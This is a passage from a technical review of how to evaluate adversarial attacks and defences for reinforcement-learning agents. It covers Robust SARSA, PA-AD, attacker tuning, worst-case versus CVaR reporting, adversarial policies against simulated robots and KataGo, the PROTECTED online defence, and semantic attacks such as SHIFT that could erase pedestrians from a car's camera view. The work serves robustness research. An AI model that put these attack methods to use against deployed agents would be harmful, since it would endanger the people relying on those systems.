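where $\hat a$ is the director's choice. The director has at most 18 actions to choose from on Atari, however large the picture is. For robots with continuous actions, the actor brings the victim's action as close as possible to the director's target. In theory, the best director combined with a perfect actor is the most harmful attacker in the ball. The price is that the actor needs the victim's gradients. Against a purifier, PA-AD could therefore end up half adaptive, with a director that learns from the purified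 agent's returns and an actor that ignores the purifier.

Robust SARSA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, is simpler. The attacker records the victim's episodes and trains a network $Q_{\text{RS}}$ to predict the return after each action. At each step of the attack, it looks for the observation that leads to the action with the lowest predicted return:

$$\tilde s_t=\arg\min_{x\in B_\epsilon(s_t)}Q_{\text{RS}}\big(s_t,\pi(x)\big).$$

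An ordinary value network can make erratic predictions for actions the victim seldom takes, which may mislead an attack that relies on it. Robust SARSA adds a training term that keeps the prediction steady when the action changes slightly. The attacker trains networks with several weights for this term and keeps the one that yields the most damaging attack. The network's predictions assume no further attack, so this method considers lasting damage but does not plan its later steps.

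The table shows how the choice of attack, at an L-infinity budget of 0.15, affects the apparent robustness of agents in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. MaxDiff changes the victim's action as much as possible at each step. The figures come from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*.

| Attack | No defence | SA penalty | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,687 | 4,292 | 5,469 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 4,986 | 5,496 |
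| MaxDiff | 1,759 | 4,662 | 5,328 |
| Robust SARSA | 268 | 3,412 | 4,124 |
| SA-RL | −872 | 2,511 | 3,694 |
| PA-AD | −2,580 | −1,296 | 2,986 |

The agent trained with the SA penalty loses more than its entire return in the last row, although the first three rows alone would suggest that the penalty is a complete solution. Nakanishi and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the 2020 work, which defined the worst-case attacker but offered no practical way to train one that accounts for long-term reward. PA-ATLA does well in the last row partly because it was trained against PA-AD, the attack used there.

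SHIFT relies on the victim's Q-values instead of learning to plan in this way. PA-AD's split between director and actor would suit a semantic attack, because the actor does not have to search a norm ball. A director could learn which wrong action does the most long-term harm, and a diffusion model could generate a realistic frame that leads the victim to take it. This combination might be considerably stronger than SHIFT.

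### Tuning the attacker for each defence

A learned attacker has its own settings, such as learning rates, and poor settings can make a strong method harmless. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published the largest test of this so far. They trained six defences for simulated robots and attacked each agent with every combination of settings on a fixed grid, using three random seeds per combination. A companion paper by the same team reports the computing times.

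| Attack | Settings varied | Combinations | Attackers | CPU-hours per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust SARSA | learning rate, weight of the steadiness term, speed of target updates | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| SA-RL | two learning rates, entropy bonus, form of the output, initial randomness | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| PA-AD | two learning rates, entropy bonus, activation function, clipping range | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |
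| Total | | 776 | 2,328 | 1,382 |

Earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200 attackers per agent. The 2021 evaluation by Zhang and colleagues was at the upper end, with 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers and 30 versions of Robust SARSA.

Andam and colleagues then tested whether the same settings work best against every defence. For each defence, they listed the most damaging 5% of the 432 PA-AD settings (about 22) and compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 with four settings in common would score 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, so an evaluator who tunes an attack on one defence and reuses the settings on another will probably overestimate the second defence's robustness.

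Some of the difference may be due to chance. An attacker in the top 5% might not make it again if retrained against the same defence with the same settings and a new seed. Comparing lists from two seeds on one defence would show how similar the lists are when only the seed changes.

The kind of attack also mattered. Andam and colleagues report the lowest return under each attack for six defences in three environments. Robust SARSA, the oldest of the three attacks, produced the lowest return in ten of these eighteen cases, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one. For a PA-ATLA agent in Walker2d, the lowest return was 4,701 under SA-RL, 3,737 under PA-AD and 1,624 under Robust SARSA. Without Robust SARSA, the agent's worst return would have seemed more than twice as high. PA-AD may have done poorly partly because the new implementation uses a different formula for the actor's search than the original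 code does.

The most dramatic result was in HalfCheetah, where the WocaR agent that Andam and colleagues trained scored 5,666 without an attack and −89 against the most damaging attacker. They had left out the SA penalty that WocaR normally includes, to measure what each method contributes by itself, so this result does not refute the published defence. When they added the penalty in the companion paper, the agent scored 4,786 without an attack and never less than 4,397 under attack.

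Robust SARSA alone had reduced the version of WocaR without the penalty to 401, so exposing its weakness did not take thousands of attackers. The result is better evidence of how much WocaR depends on the penalty than of the value of a huge search.

### Grid search, random search and cost

An evaluator who cannot run a full grid search might try random settings instead. Andam and colleagues tried 7, 14, 28 and 56 random settings of Robust SARSA against PA-ATLA agents. None of these searches found a stronger attack than the full grid, but they came closer as the number of samples grew. The grid had 144 combinations, so the result does not show that grid search is better for the same amount of computing. The advantage of grid search is that other researchers can repeat it exactly if the paper lists the values. Andam and colleagues say that earlier papers often did not list them.

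On a machine with 64 processor cores, 1,382 CPU-hours take about 22 hours, which is manageable for one agent. But the companion paper used 33,168 CPU-hours for eight methods in three environments, not counting the tests used to choose the agents. Robots like these have fewer than twenty sensor readings. Attacks on camera images would take far more computation if they had to draw a realistic frame at each of the two million steps for which the SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained.

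Evaluators can avoid some of this computation by starting with attacks that need little processor time and using the rest on the agents that survive. This works because one successful attacker is enough to show that a policy fails, while many unsuccessful ones are needed to suggest that it is robust. Robust SARSA took about 24 minutes of processor time per attacker, compared with 43 minutes for PA-AD, and it often did more damage. Evaluators who rank the surviving defences should still search equally hard against each of them.

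### Mean return, worst-case return and CVaR

Averaging an agent's returns across attacks can hide a severe failure. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* ranks its agents by average return across five attacks, and the agent with the SA penalty in Ant averages a respectable 2,855. A real attacker would use the most damaging of the five, PA-AD, which reduces the agent's return to −1,296.

The worst-case return is an agent's lowest return against any attacker. Conditional value at risk, or $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$, is the average return over the fraction $\alpha$ of attackers that produce the lowest returns. This invented example compares three agents, each tested against 20 attackers.

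| Agent | Returns under the 20 attackers | Mean | Worst case | $\text{CVaR}_{0.2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | eighteen of 5,000, one of 1,000, one of 0 | 4,550 | 0 | 2,750 |
| B | twenty of 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| C | nineteen of 4,500, one of 3,500 | 4,450 | 3,500 | 4,250 |

With $\alpha=0.2$, CVaR averages the four lowest returns. Agent A has the highest mean return, although it does very badly against two attackers. B has the highest worst-case return, and C has the highest CVaR. C does better than B against all but one attacker.

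Something similar happened in Walker2d, where Andam and colleagues compared the SA penalty with Advis, their own defence, which estimates returns under attack by reweighting ordinary training episodes. The worst-case return was 2,155 for Advis and 401 for the SA penalty. Advis also had the higher CVaR for $\alpha$ up to 0.02, but the SA penalty had the higher CVaR above that. Andam and colleagues suggest using a small $\alpha$ where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where they matter less.

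Unlike the worst-case return, CVaR can rise when an evaluator adds more attackers. If the evaluator adds 20 badly tuned attackers to the example, all of which leave agent A with 5,000, the worst 20% now consists of eight attackers, and A's CVaR rises from 2,750 to 3,875 although the agent hasn't changed. The worst case is the better headline figure against an attacker who can tune and choose. CVaR is useful beside it, as long as the paper states exactly which attackers were included.

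The paper should also state what its CVaR averages over. RoAd-RL computes CVaR over episodes, so the result measures an agent's performance in its worst episodes rather than against the most dangerous attackers.

### Seeds and selection

The lowest of many noisy averages tends to be too low. Suppose 200 attackers all leave an agent with a true average of 4,000, and single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 600. If the evaluator runs 50 episodes per attacker, each average has a standard error of about 85, and the lowest of the 200 will typically be near 3,770. With 1,000 episodes for each of 2,328 attackers, the lowest will be near 3,930. Rerunning the attacker with the lowest average on new episodes removes the bias and takes very little compute compared with the search.

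Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per attacker but summarised them by the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters. This makes the figures more stable but hides rare failures. If a robot scored 5,000 in 800 episodes and 0 in the other 200, its mean would be 4,000 and its interquartile mean 5,000. The choice is odd because they themselves warn against averages that conceal catastrophes. Reporting the mean and a low percentile of the episodes would have shown these failures.

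Training is also random, so two agents trained identically may differ in robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each method, attacked them all and reported the one with median robustness. The median agent shows what a user of the method can expect, whereas the best would reflect a lucky run. Andam and colleagues used only three training seeds, which is understandable when evaluating a single agent takes 1,382 CPU-hours.

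The way training settings are selected can also favour the defence. Andam and colleagues chose each method's settings partly by running the full set of attackers on the remaining candidates and keeping the one that did best. Some of the winner's score may come from attackers that happened to train badly against it. Attackers trained against the chosen agent with new seeds would give a fairer estimate.

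### Shared libraries

Shared software makes such evaluations easier to repeat, but it can also spread mistakes. Andam and colleagues found an error in the original code for the SA penalty on robots. The code searches for the worst observation in the ball by following the gradient and adding random noise. It needs the noise because the search begins at the true observation, where the gradient is zero. The error made the steps very small early in training, so the search could hardly get started. Later defences built on this code and inherited the error. Andam and colleagues also found published formulas that the accompanying code did not follow, such as the extra weight WocaR is supposed to give to critical states.

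The advrl library keeps each defence and attack in a separate file and includes Robust SARSA, SA-RL and PA-AD. For each run, it records the seeds, the exact command and the return of every episode. It also saves the averages and variances used to normalise the robot's sensor readings, because changing them would change how large a physical change a given epsilon allows.

RoAd-RL covers more kinds of agent but has weaker attacks. Mohan and colleagues tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, using three seeds and 115,200 episodes in total. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which alters only the most influential readings. All three work one step at a time, and none learns from the episode.

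In LunarLander, FGSM reduced an undefended DQN's score to 0.793 and PGD reduced it only to 0.848, although PGD is FGSM repeated in small steps. Mohan and colleagues take this as a sign that one step is enough to push the agent into a bad decision. The library's default settings may also explain the gap. PGD takes ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, so without a random start it reaches the edge of the ball in a given reading only if the gradient has the same sign at every step, while FGSM goes straight to the edge. Rerunning PGD with larger steps would be an easy way to test this.

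Making RoAd-RL's attacks adaptive looks feasible too. The library lets users supply the policy object that the attack differentiates, so an evaluator could put the defence inside that object.

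## Should the defender be allowed to respond to the new attack?

Sun and colleagues published SHIFT after the five defences they tested it against, so none of those defences could have been trained against it. An evaluator can let the defender retrain, then let the attacker adapt to the retrained defence. The result depends heavily on where the evaluator stops this exchange.

At the invented crossing, a car that trusts its camera earns −2 per step when the attacker swaps every observation. If its designers retrain it against this attacker, it learns to reverse what it sees and earns 0.9. If the attacker then stops swapping observations, the car drives at every pedestrian and earns −2 again.

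| Last move in the test | Return | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker attacks the published defence | −2 | whether protection against older attacks carries over to the new one |
| The designers retrain the defence | 0.9 | whether the defence can learn to counter an attacker who never changes |
| The attacker adapts | −2 | whether the retrained defence withstands the new kind of attack in general |

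Stopping after the retraining can only flatter the defender. Let $\nu_0$ be the attacker in the training, $\pi_1$ the retrained policy and $J$ the return. Then

$$\min_\nu J(\pi_1,\nu)\le J(\pi_1,\nu_0),$$

because $\nu_0$ is only one of the attackers on the left. The gap is likely to be large, since the training selected $\pi_1$ for doing well against $\nu_0$ in particular.

The attacker and defender could keep responding to each other indefinitely, but there is a practical reason to let the attacker go last. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. An attacker can then study the frozen policy.

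The best evidence comes from competitive games, where the attacker is an opponent who may make any legal move, so there is no norm bound to dispute. The victim also sees the true position, so the attack does not hide information that a good player would need.

### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play, or playing against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers trained a new blocker against the frozen runner, using the runner's actions but not its network. This took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the runner.

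The new blocker won 86% of games without ever standing up, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the same blocker. The attack therefore worked by influencing what the runner observed.

Fine-tuning the runner against this blocker reduced the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A test that stopped there would have made the defence look successful. But when the researchers repeated the attack on the fine-tuned runner, the new blocker won at least as often as the first one had before the fine-tuning.

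The fine-tuning had some benefit. The new blocker won differently, by tripping the runner up, a change that win rates alone would not have shown. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that the runner had become harder to confuse, and suggest training against many more adversaries.

A runner fine-tuned only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Fine-tuning against both opponents mostly prevented this, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

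### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced attackers that learn by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. One early attack exploited KataGo's tendency to pass. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a patch that prevents KataGo from passing while it has legal moves outside its own territory.

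The patch did not stop a different attack, known as the cyclic attack. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo keeps predicting a win until it is too late to save the ring. When KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, the attacker won 97.3% of games against the ordinary program and 95.7% against the patched one. The same attacker loses to human amateurs.

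From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. By May 2023, KataGo without any search beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games. A retrained attacker still won 47% of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One of these two was nine rounds of alternating training, in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that attacker. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the results after the attackers adapted.

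| Defence | Attacker | KataGo-style defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | new "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More positions, May 2024 | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | separately trained | 512 | 81% |
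| Nine rounds of training | separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The developers added examples of this attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, but the May version still lost most of its games to another cyclic attacker.

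Results from an unadapted attack can be very misleading. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against the vision transformer at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the attacker won 78%, even though the defender searched 128 times as much.

Tseng and colleagues found that countering any fixed attack took little computing. Over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. A defender who can choose when to stop the exchange can therefore get a good result with much less computing than the attacker used. However, the attacks still took much less computing than the defended program's entire training. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of that computing, and the ninth attacker used 26%.

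The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker stopped improving at a 4% win rate against a victim using 4,096 visits of search, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended program at high visits. A fair report would give the attacker's win rate at several search levels and the compute used to train it.

Letting the attacker go last does not help if the attacker learns badly. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against, but the ninth attacker beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues therefore concluded that the earlier attackers had done poorly because they got stuck during training, rather than because those versions were robust. Their separately trained attacker was a useful check because it started from an early version of the cyclic attacker and had no access to the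 intermediate versions of KataGo.

### Newer results from other games

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports letting the attacker go last. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), opponents trained against frozen game-playing policies eventually beat them more than half the time, for every method compared. Policies trained against a varied pool of opponents were still generally harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent.

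*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attackers who control a bystander instead of the victim's direct opponent. Simple retraining did not stop these attacks. A more elaborate retraining method, PATROL, worked in two-player zero-sum games, but only if the defender already knew about the attacker's agent. A defender facing an adaptive attacker could not rely on knowing this.

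Cooperative games need an extra rule against sabotage, because a partner who refuses to help can ruin any policy's score. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) uses attacks designed to find weaknesses without sabotage. In the cooking game Overcooked, a policy that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with an adversarial partner. In another game, policies trained with adversarial partners of this kind kept high scores against two such attacks, so retraining does not always fail.

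### PROTECTED: a defence that learns during deployment

When a defence keeps adapting after deployment, the attacker faces a policy that can change. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents PROTECTED, which is designed to keep adapting by choosing among several trained policies.

In training, PROTECTED starts with a set of one policy. It then searches for a new policy and an attacker against which the new policy does much better than any policy already in the set. It adds the new policy to the set and repeats the search.

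1. Draw a policy at random, using weights that are equal at first.
2. Run that policy for a whole episode and record the return.
3. Divide the return by the probability of drawing that policy, and add the result to the policy's running total. The division compensates for policies that PROTECTED seldom draws.
4. Recompute the weights, making each proportional to $e^{\eta\times\text{total}}$, where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning.

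PROTECTED has a guarantee about regret, which is the return lost by not using the best single policy in the set from the start. If there are $K$ policies, $T$ episodes and $H$ steps per episode, with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret per episode is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}.$$

For five policies and 800 episodes, this is about 20% of the highest possible return. Reducing it to 5% would take nearly 13,000 episodes. PROTECTED learned faster in the experiments, identifying its best policy within 800 episodes.

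On the simulated robot Ant, PROTECTED scored 4,312 under PA-AD, while the best of three static defences scored 3,164. Without an attack, it also scored slightly higher than they did. All these attacks stayed within a norm bound, and there is a theoretical reason to doubt that the results would carry over to SHIFT. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can efficiently guarantee vanishing regret relative to every possible policy. Their proof uses an attacker who makes one state look like another with very different rewards and consequences. They suggest that a norm bound might rule out such cases, but a semantic attack creates them deliberately.

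The set of policies may also need to be very large. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with only two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies leaves a substantial gap, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is over a million policies. In their robot experiments, however, three policies were enough to beat the static defences.

### What a fair test of online learning must fix

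The test has to specify what feedback the defence receives. PROTECTED needs the true return after every episode. A game-playing agent may have access to the final score, but a car with a falsified camera may get no sign of a mistake until it hits someone. If PROTECTED receives the true return and the other defences don't, the comparison partly measures the benefit of that extra information.

The score should include the learning period. If an agent fails in its first 300 episodes and then plays perfectly, those failures won't appear in its final return, but they will appear in a plot of average return from the first episode onwards. The evaluator should also say whether the agent's weights are reset for each attacker or carried over from the last one.

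Whether the attacker can change matters just as much. Liu and colleagues tested constant attackers and attackers that switched on and off. The regret guarantee covers any sequence of attackers, but low regret need not mean a high return. Suppose policy A scores 100 against one attacker and 0 against another, while policy B does the reverse. If the two attackers take turns, each policy averages 50. A defence that also averages 50 has no regret, although choosing the right policy every time would earn 100.

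An attack on one member of the set may fail once PROTECTED switches to another. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that the attacker should solve

$$\min_\nu\max_\omega\;\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\omega}\big[J(\pi,\nu)\big],$$

where $\omega$ is the set of weights. This finds the attacker who does the most harm after the defence has found its best response. It still assumes that the attacker then stays the same. A stronger test would add an attacker who knows the current weights and changes between episodes, and perhaps one who works out from the victim's first few actions which policy is running.

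Static defences should get a training budget similar to PROTECTED's, because PROTECTED took about twice as long to train as its rivals. It would also be useful to apply the same selection rule to five ordinary policies trained with different random seeds, as a control to show how much of the benefit comes from how PROTECTED builds its set.

### Defences for semantic attacks

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a new defence with results against SHIFT. Some recent ideas might help, such as checking the camera against other sensors. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) does this for robots that follow written instructions, comparing the robot's appearance in the camera image with the position measured by its internal sensors.

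The researchers tested this defence against attackers who place a printed-looking patch in the image. They let the attackers adapt, in one case by penalising any patch that disturbed the image features belonging to the robot. As they increased the penalty, the attack's success rate fell to about that of a patch of random noise. This is good evidence about patches, but an attack that erases a pedestrian may not change how the robot itself looks, so the defence could miss it.

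*Towards Safe World Models* recommends wider checks, including whether camera images agree with wheel odometry, which measures how far a vehicle has moved. Odometry could expose a false image from SHIFT-I that shows the car already past the crosswalk. Detecting a pedestrian erased by SHIFT-O would take another sensor, such as radar.

Another approach is to keep a record of which true states remain possible. Venkatesh and colleagues update this set, $M_t$, in two steps:

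$$M_t'=M_t\cap B_\epsilon(\tilde s_t),\qquad M_{t+1}=\{s':P(s'\mid m,a_t)>0\text{ for some }m\in M_t'\}.$$

The agent keeps only the states that the attacker could have turned into the current observation, then works out where those states could lead. For a semantic attack, a designer could replace the norm ball with the set of all states that the attacker could make look like the current observation. If the attacker can only erase pedestrians, a car could use the states it keeps to remember a pedestrian it has just seen, and brake even if the attacker then erases that pedestrian.

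However, any crossing that looks empty might then hide a pedestrian the car had never seen, so a fully pessimistic car would brake at all of them. To do better, it would need information the attacker cannot falsify, such as a trustworthy frame every few seconds. Venkatesh and colleagues also used exact models of how their small environments work, which nobody has for a city street. Their order of play is still a good example for future tests. They froze each defended agent before training attackers against it, and let some attackers see the agent's set of possible states.

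### Does an attack paper owe the defender a reply?

Attack researchers can reasonably object that finding a weakness and fixing it are different jobs. If they had to invent a defence before publishing, users would learn of the weakness later, or never. It would be unreasonable to require every paper to do both, but some do. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that makes a policy imitate behaviour the attacker chooses, and a training method that makes the policy less sensitive to false observations, especially early in an episode.

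Retraining an existing defence is a much smaller request. Gleave and colleagues reused their attack's training procedure to fine-tune the victim, and Sun and colleagues had already fine-tuned DMBP on rotated and shifted frames. Doing the same with SHIFT looks feasible, because generating 100,000 false frames to pair with the true ones would take less than six hours at 0.2 seconds per frame.

The attacker could also adapt SHIFT afterwards with little work. They could keep the same image generator and would only need to substitute the new policy and Q-values, include any purifier in the guidance, and retune the guidance strength.

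Attack researchers have little incentive to retrain a defence well, and they may fail even if they try. Schott and colleagues note that an agent can be left with nothing to learn from if attacks are too strong, and learns little if they are weak. A failed attempt is therefore only modest evidence that the defence cannot be repaired. Publishing the attack's code, as Sun and colleagues did, lets the defence's designers try to repair it themselves.

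How much testing an attack paper needs depends on its conclusion. Attacking the published versions is enough to show that those versions fail under the new threat model. Sun and colleagues conclude more broadly that agents with image inputs are vulnerable to semantic attacks in general. To support that, they would need to retrain at least the most promising defences and attack them again. Likewise, designers who claim to have repaired a defence must test it against an adapted attack themselves, rather than leave that to the next attack paper.
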